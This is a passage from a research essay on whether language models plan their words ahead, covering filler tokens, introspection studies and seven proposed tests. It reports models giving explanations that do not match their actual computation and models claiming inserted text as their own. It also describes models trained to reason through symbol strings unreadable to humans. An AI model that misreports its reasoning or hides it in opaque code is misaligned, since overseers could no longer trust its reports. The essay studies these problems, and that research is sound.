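It is also unclear whether the irrelevant traces help at test time or only during training. At test time, a model might use the trace for extra computation, as DeepSeek V3 uses dots. During training, the traces might teach the model how squares, walls and neighbours work in mazes generally. One could test this by stopping a trained model from writing a trace and checking whether it still finds the path.

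Either way, the model wrote an irrelevant trace because every example in its training data had one, not because it had worked out that the trace would be useful.

### Useful text and text chosen for its usefulness

Filler $u$ is useful for a question $x$ if the probability of the right answer $r$ after the filler, $p(r \mid u, x)$, is higher than when the model answers at once. The model chooses the filler *for* its usefulness if the probability of writing it, $p(u \mid x)$, depends on that difference, so that the model would write the filler less often if it stopped helping. Filler can be useful without being chosen for that reason, just as music that somebody else put on can help a person concentrate.

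In most filler experiments, the researchers put the dots in the prompt, so $p(u \mid x)$ does not affect the results, which are therefore not evidence about why a model would write the dots itself.

Brauer and colleagues gave the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 systems of equations and let it write its own filler before answering. It was right 28.7% of the time without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with counting. Those figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it followed the format, but supplying the filler raised accuracy by a similar amount, so leaving out the other attempts is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

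This is closer to the Einstein case, because Kimi K2.5 produced the text that helped it. But the prompt told it not to reason in words and showed examples with filler dots before the answer. It would probably have copied that format just as readily if the dots had been useless. In 21% of attempts, it skipped the dots and answered immediately. If it had skipped them mainly on problems where dots don't help, that would be some evidence that it used dots because they helped, but the researchers report only how often it skipped them.

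Whether filler helps doesn't seem to depend much on who writes it. Claude Opus 4.5 got 82.0% of multiplication problems right when Baherwani and colleagues had it write "pause" repeatedly, and 80.7% when they supplied the repeated word themselves, a difference within the margin of error.

Even if filler were more common before right answers than before wrong ones, that wouldn't show that the model chose to use it either. Filler that helps would be more common before right answers even if a coin toss decided when the model wrote it, just as "theory of" would be more common before "relativity".

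If a model needs the text it writes to solve a problem, it should write more when the problem is harder. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of a model's traces with the number of steps the search algorithm A* needed. On mazes of the kind the model had trained on, the two measures ranked the mazes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But its training traces were longer for harder mazes, so it could have learned this by imitation. On an unfamiliar kind of maze, the correlation was 0.02. The model was also given 100 grids with open space between start and goal, where finding a path is trivial. It solved 5 of them, and in many cases kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. The length of the text therefore depended on how familiar the maze was, not on how much work it required.

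Training could, in principle, create the missing dependence. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem many times, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. If $A$ is how much better an attempt did than the average, and $r$ now stands for whatever answer the attempt gave, the usual method changes the model's weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla \log p(u \mid x) \;+\; A\,\nabla \log p(r \mid u, x),$$

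averaged over the attempts. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the weights that most increases the quantity after it. The term with $p(u \mid x)$ makes a filler more likely if it came before a successful answer. The term with $p(r \mid u, x)$ makes that answer more likely once the filler is there.

Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B in this way but left out the term with $p(u \mid x)$, so the training never directly rewarded a choice of filler. The prompt listed the available kinds of filler and told the model it could reason "in an encoded manner" by choosing among them. After about 30 training steps on multiplication, the model strongly preferred the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"), colours and fruits.

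The researchers think training can favor useful fillers even without rewarding them directly, because the choice of filler affects how likely the right answer is. But the same weights produce the filler and the answer, so training on the answers could shift the choice of filler as a side effect. The later results fit this second explanation better. In a test on 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% when the researchers supplied random numbers and 73.3% when it wrote random numbers itself. These differences are small enough to be chance.

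Filler made of the NATO alphabet raised the model's accuracy by 2.9 points before training but lowered it by 1.7 points after. Baherwani and colleagues don't make clear whether this was the same training run in which the model settled on NATO words. If it was, the model ended up favouring a filler that lowered its accuracy. Either way, a strong preference for some irrelevant text isn't evidence that a model writes the text because it helps.

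In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added new symbols with no prior meaning to a model's vocabulary and had the model write a short string of them before each response. In an initial stage, the model could use a written chain of thought when producing the symbols. When producing the response, it could use the symbols but not the chain of thought, so anything it needed from the chain of thought had to pass through the symbols. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward both good responses and the strings of symbols that had led to them. The model did about as well as with an ordinary chain of thought on mathematics, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts, while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

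Unlike a fixed row of dots, these strings can differ from one question to the next, so they may carry information in a code that only the model can use, even though they mean no more to a human reader than dots do. Training made the model more likely to write such text because similar text had led to good answers. Among these studies, the strings are the clearest case of a model writing such text for that reason.

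But that is a fact about the model's past, and a trained habit can continue after it stops being useful. For its use of the symbols to count as intentional under Ward and colleagues' test, the model would also have to change what it writes once the answer is guaranteed. The model can end its string of symbols early, so researchers could put the answer in the prompt and check whether it does.

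## Whether a model can tell its intended words from accidental ones

People usually find out why someone said something by asking them, and Anscombe's account of intention starts from the question "Why?". A researcher could ask LLaMA why it wrote "theory". The answer would be good evidence only if it depended on whatever caused the model to write the word, and language models can give convincing explanations that don't depend on the actual cause.

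### Explanations that fit the text

Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimates the sum and, in parallel, works out its last digit, then combines the two results to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method schools teach, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. Similarly, LLaMA's explanation for writing "theory" might be a good description of why a person would write it.

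This problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) cites a 2023 warning by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents the computation behind its answer.

A model can even explain a choice it had not made when it was told to make one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. As in Shanahan's game of Twenty Questions, the models made no secret choice, and when they had to reveal one, their answers varied across the ten options. Once a model had named an option, it kept to it about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported that option. When the researchers instead wrote a choice and a reason for it into the context, the models reported both correctly, so they could report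 a hidden choice when there was one.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether models know what they chose earlier in a conversation. The researchers asked fifteen models for a preference, then calmly told each one that it had picked the other option, though its original answer was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its answer included its reasons, but 51.7% of the time when the researchers left only the choice. Three other models became significantly easier to fool without their reasons, while six caught the false claim nearly every time with or without them. DeepSeek-R1 apparently relied heavily on rereading its reasons. LLaMA wrote no reasons for choosing "theory", so it would have no reasons to reread.

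*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* proposes that people, too, partly work out what they meant by hearing themselves say it. Even so, to learn whether LLaMA was aiming at "relativity", researchers would need an answer from the model that depends on what happened in the network before it wrote "theory".

### Inserting a word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can tell their intended words from accidental ones. Lindsey gave the models a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

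Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the inserted word. (The vector was the activations just before a model answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words.) The text had not changed, but the models claimed more often that they had meant to say "bread", and they invented reasons for saying it. In one case, the model recognised that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

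The effect depended on the word and the timing. The models called the word unintended less often with the matching vector than with a vector for an unrelated word. Adding the vector only at the later question, after "bread" was already in the text, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked how well the model could still repeat the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten it.

Of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey compared the models on 50 pairs of sentences and words, using whichever layer and strength worked best for each model. Picking the best of many settings inflates small effects, so the smaller effects may be partly luck. Opus 4 and 4.1 both date from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

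A model could answer Lindsey's question by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by comparing "bread" with the prediction it had computed before the reply. Lindsey calls that earlier prediction an "intention" because the program draws the model's replies from such predictions. The text was the same with and without the vector, so the change in the answers must have come from the activations.

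However, the vector may have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the activations at "The painting hung crookedly" also represent bread, then "bread" is a sensible reply, and a model that worked out its reply again would also accept it. The model's ability to repeat the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy words correctly while representing their topic wrongly. The rhyme studies had the same problem, because steering at "brick" may have changed the cue for the rhyme rather than a plan.

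### Checking whether the word fits

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay responding to Lindsey's work, accepts that the model uses its earlier activations but doubts that this amounts to introspection. People sometimes post something that makes no sense, then explain that a cat walked across the keyboard or that they replied to the wrong comment. To predict such text, a model has to detect when a word doesn't fit and predict that an excuse will follow. Reusing its earlier predictions to do this would save computation. On this view, the vector for "bread" signals that bread would be a natural topic here, so the model no longer predicts an excuse for the word.

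Lindsey's own explanation is fairly similar. Lindsey proposes a circuit that checks how likely the reply was given the earlier activations, and acknowledges that tracking unlikely words helps predict text in general. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call an expectation about the next word an intention when the model is writing the text.

Researchers could test this by inserting "bread" into someone else's message in the conversation and asking the model whether that person meant it. If the vector also made the model more likely to say yes in this case, the check would be about whether the word fits the conversation, not whether the model had intended it.

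More ordinary tests suggest that models often judge whether they wrote a text by whether anything in it looks out of place. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that favoured the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. Under the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

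An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model said it hadn't written the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the inserted reply as its own. A model's claims about which words are its own can therefore differ from how it treats those words.

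Some of the clues had nothing to do with intention. In longer transcripts of agents at work, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign of who wrote the text, and removing them substantially changed the results. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded.

Nguyen and colleagues asked ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters Lindsey's exact question, after inserting the opening of a reply that the model would normally have refused to write. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these replies. When they denied intending one, they mostly cited safety rules. Removing the direction in the activations that produces refusals almost eliminated the difference between their answers about tampered and untampered replies. The models seem to have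 detected mainly that the reply broke their rules.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not someone had. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had done best of the ten models on Lindsey's version of the question, claiming only 12.7% of the tampered replies as its own. If the models were simply reporting a record of what they had intended, their answers should not have depended so much on the wording.

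Models can also treat inserted words as their own, even when nobody asks about them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) used a program to replace every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. After "scarf" appeared in its text, Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

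Cetoli tested 19 open models in this way, on 100 questions with 101 replacements each. Between 1% and 46% of a model's replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced. Yet every model assigned lower probabilities to the words that followed. The average of $-\log p$ over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in a normal answer. In the most affected model, gpt-oss-20B, a typical token had about 58% of its usual probability, but only 13% of replies remarked on the odd word. A replacement can therefore affect a model's predictions without the model being able to report what happened.

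### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey also tested more directly whether models can report on their activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added a vector for some concept in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

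Other groups have found similar effects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms, when the prompt explained how such detection might work. The researchers stopped injecting before they asked, so the model could only use traces left in its earlier activations. Macar, Yang and colleagues found no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the later phases of training. But Lederman and Mahowald found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that large open models can often tell that something is unusual but not what it is. To report an intention to reach "relativity", a model would have to identify the word, not just notice that something was active.

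*Introspection or Entropy*, a post on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation for the detections. An injection may just make a model less sure of any confident answer, which moves a firm "no" towards "yes". In 14 open models, injections shifted answers to "Did you detect a thought?" about as much as answers to questions like "Is the Earth flat?" The average difference between the two shifts was 0.013 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16, though individual models showed large differences in both directions. One of the *Latent Introspection* researchers replied that the post's author had kept injecting while the model answered, which the researchers had avoided in their own experiment.

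This criticism applies less to the inserted-word experiment. If the vector for "bread" had only made the model uncertain, a vector for an unrelated word should have made it accept "bread" about as often, but it did not. The content of the vector therefore mattered, even if the model was only checking for fit.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

If LLaMA wrote "the theory of" in order to reach "relativity", it must have been able to represent one word while writing others. Lindsey tested this by telling models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The measure was the cosine similarity between the activations $h$ at each token and the vector $v$ for aquariums:

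$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All the models represented the concept more strongly than unrelated words, and more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising them a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as telling them to. Mentioning in the prompt that the user often thinks about aquariums had little or no effect.

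In Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had little influence on which word came next. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at the last layer.

The test shows that a concept can be active while a model writes unrelated words. But the prompt dictated those words, so the concept didn't help choose them, whereas "relativity" would have to help choose "theory". The effect may also be less deliberate than it sounds. A reader commenting on *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a LessWrong post about Lindsey's paper, suggested that the models may just pay more attention to an instruction to think of something than to one not to. Lindsey proposes a similar mechanism, in which the instruction marks the concept as worth attending to.

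### Words that are never out of place

A model can label "bread" as unintended because the word doesn't fit a sentence about a painting. But "the theory of" fits a story about Einstein's lecture, so a model that checks for fit would accept the phrase as intended whether it came from a plan, from word association or from an experimenter who typed it in.

Bayes' theorem shows how little the answer would tell us. If $A$ means that LLaMA chose the phrase to reach "relativity", and "yes" means that it claims the phrase as intended, then

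$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid A)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

Suppose LLaMA would output "yes" 95% of the time if it had chosen the phrase for that purpose, and 93% of the time if it had not (the figures are invented). A "yes" would then raise the odds of $A$ by only about 2%.

Lindsey's question is also about whether the model meant to say a word, not what the word was for. LLaMA might have strongly predicted "theory" before writing it without representing "relativity" at all. LLaMA would then be right to say it had meant to write "theory", in Lindsey's sense of "intention", but that would not make the word a means to anything.

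Asking a model directly whether it wrote "theory" to reach "relativity" would suggest the answer. Anyone who read the finished sentence could also give that explanation, because they would see that "relativity" followed "theory".

LLaMA 2-7B is poorly suited to this kind of questioning. Nguyen and colleagues found that models with 3 or 4 billion parameters could barely distinguish tampered replies from their own, or got the difference backwards, and that the ability appeared only in models with 8 billion or more. In Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts, models without the later phases of training did no better than chance. A "no" from LLaMA when asked whether it had aimed at "relativity" would also be weak evidence, because it could have planned the phrase without being able to report the plan.

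## How to test whether "the theory of" was written to reach "relativity"

Nobody has directly tested whether a model writes "theory" because that word leads to "relativity". The seven tests proposed below combine published methods, which cover most of what such a test would need.

The worked example is the text "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and he learned the". Researchers can read the exact probability that LLaMA 2-7B gives "theory" as the next word. Below, $x$ is this text, $u$ is "theory of" and $r$ is "relativ", the first token of the answer.

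In the table, association means that the model writes "theory" because the word is common after a mention of Einstein. Planning means that "relativity" is already active inside the model and makes it write "theory" because that word leads to "relativity".

| Test | Prediction from association | Prediction from planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score all continuations, including those that never reach "relativity" | The original words lose most of their advantage over a paraphrase | Some of the advantage remains |
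| 2. Use paraphrases that precede "relativity" equally often in a large corpus | No advantage remains | No firm prediction |
| 3. Score the same words with an unrelated model and with word counts | The words help equally everywhere | The words may help the model that wrote them slightly more |
| 4. Suppress or replace "relativity" inside the model before it writes "theory" | "Theory" changes no more than it does with a random direction | "Theory" becomes less likely |
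| 5. Turn the steering off and regenerate the answer from the steered words | The new answer follows no more often than chance | The new answer follows more often than chance |
| 6. Guarantee "relativity" in advance | The preference for "theory of" stays or grows | The preference weakens |
| 7. Make "theory of" stop leading to "relativity" | Other words gain in proportion to how common they already were | Words that also lead to "relativity" gain most |

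Tests 1 to 3 measure how much of Huang and colleagues' effect still needs an explanation. Only tests 4 to 7 can provide evidence of planning.

### Measuring the effect fairly

Huang and colleagues kept only texts that reached a listed answer, which creates a selection effect. To avoid it, researchers could generate 1,000 continuations of each prompt and keep them all. They would have to measure the log-odds of "relativ" at a place that doesn't depend on whether the answer appears, such as just after the first "of", and then compare the original words with a paraphrase, as before.

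Hanna and Ameisen describe the same problem in their work on couplets. When they gave a model its own second line without the last word, it almost always supplied the original rhyme. But they used only couplets that had rhymed, and they point out that this inflates the rate.

The model could still be planning in a small share of its texts even if the advantage of the original words disappears. Any advantage that remains could come from association, since stories about physicists often mention theories.

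The test also needs different paraphrases. Huang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to change the wording as much as possible, but did not ask for wording as common as the original. This favours unusual phrases, which are less likely to come before the answer. A fairer paraphrase would come before the answer as often as the original phrase does in a large collection of text. "Theory of" may have no such paraphrase, because no other phrase with that meaning comes before "relativity" nearly as often. It should be easier to find one for looser phrases, such as "the iconic symbol of" before "Japan".

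Comparing matched paraphrases tests whether wording has an effect beyond association, but not whether the model planned it. A model that plans would pick words strongly associated with the answer, so matching on association could remove the advantage of planned words too. If the original wording still has an advantage after matching, the cause could be a longer phrase that the counts didn't include.

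Word counts can also help when no match exists. Suppose that "relativity" follows 2% of the occurrences of "theory of" in a corpus and 0.3% of the occurrences of "principle of" (the figures are invented). The log-odds are then −3.9 and −5.8, a difference of 1.9. If LLaMA shows a difference of 2.2 in the story about Lily, the counts account for all but 0.3 of it. Meta has not released LLaMA 2's training text, so the counts would have to come from another corpus and would only be approximate.

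An unrelated model gives a further comparison. Huang and colleagues partly did this by having a DeepSeek model read LLaMA's text. In the samples where DeepSeek's log-odds fell by more than 1, the average fall was 3.17, compared with 2.23 for LLaMA. These figures are hard to interpret because one model may be more sensitive to wording than the other.

A better design would have both models write and both models read. Let $L_{AB}$ be the average amount by which model A's words, compared with a paraphrase, raise model B's log-odds for the answer. The extra help that words give to their own writer is

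$$S = (L_{AA} + L_{BB}) - (L_{AB} + L_{BA}).$$

If model B is more sensitive to wording in general, or model A generally writes more helpful words, that adds the same amount to both brackets and cancels out. The researchers would have to keep all the continuations, because keeping only the texts that led the model that wrote them to the answer would make $S$ larger.

If $S$ is close to zero, the lift comes from the language, not from LLaMA in particular, but LLaMA could still have chosen the words because of that lift. If $S$ is clearly positive, the reason might only be that LLaMA has unusual associations.

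### Changing "relativity" before the model writes "theory"

For the fourth test, researchers need a direction in the activations that represents "relativity" and not Einstein. They could collect two groups of texts about Einstein, one that goes on to mention relativity and one that goes on to something else, such as his violin. Subtracting the second group's average activations from the first group's should remove most of what the name contributes.

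The texts about relativity should include the word "relativity" but not "theory", as in "he finally understood relativity". Otherwise the direction might also promote "theory", and suppressing the direction would make "theory" less likely even if the model had no plan to reach "relativity".

If $d$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average of the activations $h$ over many texts, researchers can suppress "relativity" by replacing $h$ with

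$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d.$$

This removes what is unusual about $h$ along $d$ and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this formula to remove the direction that tracks which language a model is using. In this test, researchers would apply the formula at or before "he learned the" and measure how far the log-odds of "theory" fall.

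Almost any disturbance can change a model's output somewhat, so researchers need something to compare the fall in "theory" with. *Steering the Language Axis* uses random directions, scaled to make the disturbance the same size. In LLaMA 2-7B, where $h$ has 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with $d$, so it should leave "relativity" almost untouched. One random direction is not enough, because Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off random features occasionally did some harm. With 99, researchers can check whether suppressing "relativity" lowers "theory" more than any of the random directions does, which would happen by luck only 1% of the time.

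Random directions may be too easy a comparison, though, because most of them mean nothing to the model. Replacing "relativity" with another answer gives a more specific prediction:

- With "motion", a model that plans should write "laws" more often, since "laws of motion" is the usual phrase.
- With "evolution", it should write "theory" about as often as before, because "theory of" leads to that answer too.

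The researchers should also ask the model whose lecture it was. If it answers "Newton" after they put in "motion", they have changed the cue as well as the answer.

A negative result could mean that the model stores the information in more than one place. Gemma3 27B still planned its rhyme well when Maar and colleagues blocked its access to either the last word of a couplet's first line or the line break. It failed only when they blocked both.

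The effect may also be small even if the model plans. When Qwen-3 correctly wrote "an" before "accountant", only a small part of the influence on "an" passed through the features for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest came from features that promote both "a" and "an". Similarly, much of the probability of "theory" may come from features that promote any noun that suits a lecture.

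### Regenerating from the steered words

Suppose steering towards "motion" makes LLaMA write "he learned the laws of motion". To find out whether "the laws of" makes "motion" more likely, researchers could adapt Maar and colleagues' regeneration test. They would delete "motion", replace Einstein with Lily, turn off the steering and count how often LLaMA writes "motion" again. To estimate how often "motion" appears by chance, they would do the same with texts steered towards other answers. For rhymes, Maar and colleagues used 1,000 couplets per rhyme sound, with 50 second lines for each of 20 first lines.

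If "motion" returns often, the steering changed the earlier words in a way that favours the answer. But the steering may only have made the whole text more about physics. To check, the researchers could count related words such as "gravity", which should also return more often if the topic is the reason.

Steering can also make a model write the target word without preparing for it. LLaMA might produce "he learned the motion", which has no words in between to test. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they steered models towards nouns such as "accountant" in simple stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, and when the steering was too strong, they sometimes wrote only the target word.

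Nainani and colleagues put cases with nonsensical output in their "can't say" category and leave them out of their counts. In one case, strong steering against the word "for" broke a line of code, which technically met their conditions for planning. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when researchers are looking for examples of planning. But leaving them out of an estimate of how often a model plans could bring back the selection effect. Researchers making such an estimate should report how many cases they left out and whether counting them as failures changes the result.

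Someone also has to judge whether the earlier words prepare for the new answer. Hanna and Ameisen tried using a Claude model for this, but found its judgements unreliable and did the work by hand. In the proposed test, the judges should not know which texts came from steering.

### Guaranteeing "relativity"

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that wrote "theory of" in order to reach "relativity" should no longer have that reason once "relativity" is certain to appear. The simplest test is to put "relativity" after a blank, as in "he learned the ___ relativity", and ask the model to fill the blank. If the model still prefers "theory of", something other than reaching "relativity" must explain the preference, which would count against intention.

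This result is hard to interpret because "the theory of relativity" is a common phrase, so "theory of" is also the wording that fits best before "relativity". Even a model that first chose "theory of" to reach the answer would have a new reason to prefer it.

*Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) studies how the words a speaker is about to say affect the current word. Its measure, conditional pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the factor by which a word's probability changes when the words after it are known as well as the words before it. By Bayes' theorem, this measure for "theory of" equals how much the phrase helps the model reach "relativity". So the more the phrase helps, the more strongly an accurate predictor will prefer it once the answer is fixed. This is the opposite of what the test for intention requires, and it holds whether or not the model plans.

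The preference grows less when the words before the blank already make the missing word likely. One of Upadhye and Futrell's examples is "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", where the ending makes "send" much easier to predict. In "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", the ending adds little because the post office already suggests "send". The Einstein sentence is more like the post office one, since his name already makes "theory" likely. The preference might therefore hardly change when "relativity" is fixed, and researchers could mistake this for evidence that the model didn't write "the theory of" to reach "relativity".

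A better version would guarantee that "relativity" appears at the end of the story, however the model continues the prompt. The prompt could specify that the story ends with "and that was how he discovered relativity", then begin the story and stop at "he learned the". In a control version, the specified ending would be "and that was how he discovered Vienna".

Association predicts that "theory" will be more likely with the first ending, because "relativity" is now in the text, while planning predicts that it will be less likely. A fall would therefore be fairly good evidence of planning. But the model could also have learned to avoid giving away an ending, as writers often do. In that case it should also write less about light, clocks and gravity, so researchers should measure those words too.

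If "theory" does not become less likely, this is weaker evidence. LLaMA 2-7B may not treat the announcement as a guarantee, or the association between "theory" and "relativity" may hide a real drop in the model's tendency to steer toward "relativity". A larger model that follows instructions well would suit this test better.

### Blocking the usual phrase

Forbidding the token "theory" whenever the program draws the next word would reveal almost nothing new about whether LLaMA wrote "the theory of" to reach "relativity". This is the obvious test because a person who wants to mention relativity but can't use the word "theory" will find another way. But LLaMA's activations depend only on the text, which contains no sign of the ban. After "he learned the principle of", the model therefore gives "relativity" the same probability with or without the ban.

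Researchers could calculate the effect of forbidding "theory of" in advance. In the earlier invented example, where "theory of" appeared in 10% of texts, forbidding it would reduce the share of texts that reach "relativity" from 7.35% to 1.5%. This calculation uses only the probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on what produced them.

The model has to be able to read about the obstacle. For example, the prompt could begin, "The newspaper never printed the word 'theory'", and continue with a reporter's account of what the student learned from Einstein. A control version would forbid an irrelevant word, such as "weather". For every other word $w$ that could follow "the", researchers would compare its probability in the two versions and fit the line

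$$\log\frac{p_{\text{theory banned}}(w)}{p_{\text{weather banned}}(w)} = a + b\,\log p(r\mid w\text{ of},x).$$

When "theory" becomes less likely, the other words gain the probability it loses. If they gain it in proportion to how likely they already were, their probabilities all grow by the same factor and $b$ is zero. If the model chooses words because they lead to "relativity", the probabilities of words that lead there should grow most and $b$ should be positive.

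However, a rule about "theory" may also make its synonyms more likely, and synonyms such as "principle" happen to lead to "relativity". Researchers could repeat the comparison with a lecture by Darwin, keeping the right-hand side values from the Einstein story. Synonyms should become more likely in both stories, so only the difference between the two values of $b$ would suggest a search for "relativity".

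With a more capable model, researchers could avoid association almost completely by choosing an arbitrary word to lead to the answer. In Ward and colleagues' banana game, GPT-4 had to get the user to say "monkey" first, but monkeys and bananas are already associated. A story about Einstein could instead say that the professor talks about relativity only after someone mentions a teapot. In the control version, the professor *never* talks about relativity after someone mentions a teapot.

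Both versions contain nearly the same words, so association should affect them about equally. If the model brings in a teapot more often when the teapot leads to relativity, that would be good evidence that it chose the teapot for that effect. But the rule also draws attention to relativity and might give the model a goal it didn't have in the original story. Stories also tend to use the rules they set up, so the model might be following that convention.

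If the model doesn't find another way to reach "relativity", it may not have understood the rule. It might also plan in a more limited way, with "relativity" triggering one familiar phrase and no alternatives. Such a model could pass the steering test but fail this one. "Relativity" would then be a cause of "theory", but we would have little reason to think that the model uses "theory" in order to reach "relativity".

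### Sample size and choices to make in advance

Huang and colleagues report that, without the name, the original words raised LLaMA's log-odds by 2.24 ± 1.36. If 1.36 is the standard deviation across samples, it gives a rough idea of how many samples a new study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, the number is about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.36}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

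Much of the effect may disappear once the paraphrases are fair, so the study should have 58 samples, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.5. The original study probably had 17 samples, with which researchers could detect only differences of about 0.9 or more equally reliably.

These have to be 58 independent cases, such as 58 different pairs of a person and an answer. Fifty-eight stories about Einstein and relativity would mostly retest the same association. Ma and Rui dealt with this problem in their study of rhymes, which had 100 outputs from five pairs of prompts. When they replaced the activations at the line break in one layer of Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the outputs switched to the new rhyme. If the outputs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 53% to 72%. But the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so they calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing five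 pairs at random, with repeats allowed, and got 48% to 78%.

The test should include cases with less predictable wording. If LLaMA almost always writes "theory" after a mention of Einstein, suppressing "relativity" may have no visible effect even if the model can plan.

Steering also gives researchers many chances to find an effect by luck. LLaMA 2-7B has 32 layers, so trying two positions and five strengths at each layer gives 320 settings. If steering had no effect, about 16 of them would still pass a 5% significance threshold. Maar and colleagues used the layer and position at which steering worked best for each pair of rhymes. That is sensible for finding where a model stores information, but researchers running this test should choose the setting on one group of people and answers and test it on another.

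They should also decide beforehand which test matters most. If all seven tests were independent and used a 5% threshold, there would be a 30% chance of at least one false positive. The steering test is probably the best choice, because it changes the supposed cause directly and doesn't depend on the model applying a rule correctly. The written plan should specify the paraphrases, the strength of the steering and what counts as broken output. Nainani and colleagues show that such criteria are possible, since their definition of planning states which tokens have to change.

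Finally, the researchers should try the steering test on cases where the answer is better known. Suppressing "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B should make "an" less likely, and suppressing "Austin" should barely change the probability of "is" after "The capital of Texas". If the method can't detect the planning behind "an accountant", its failure to find any behind "the theory of relativity" would be very weak evidence that there was none.
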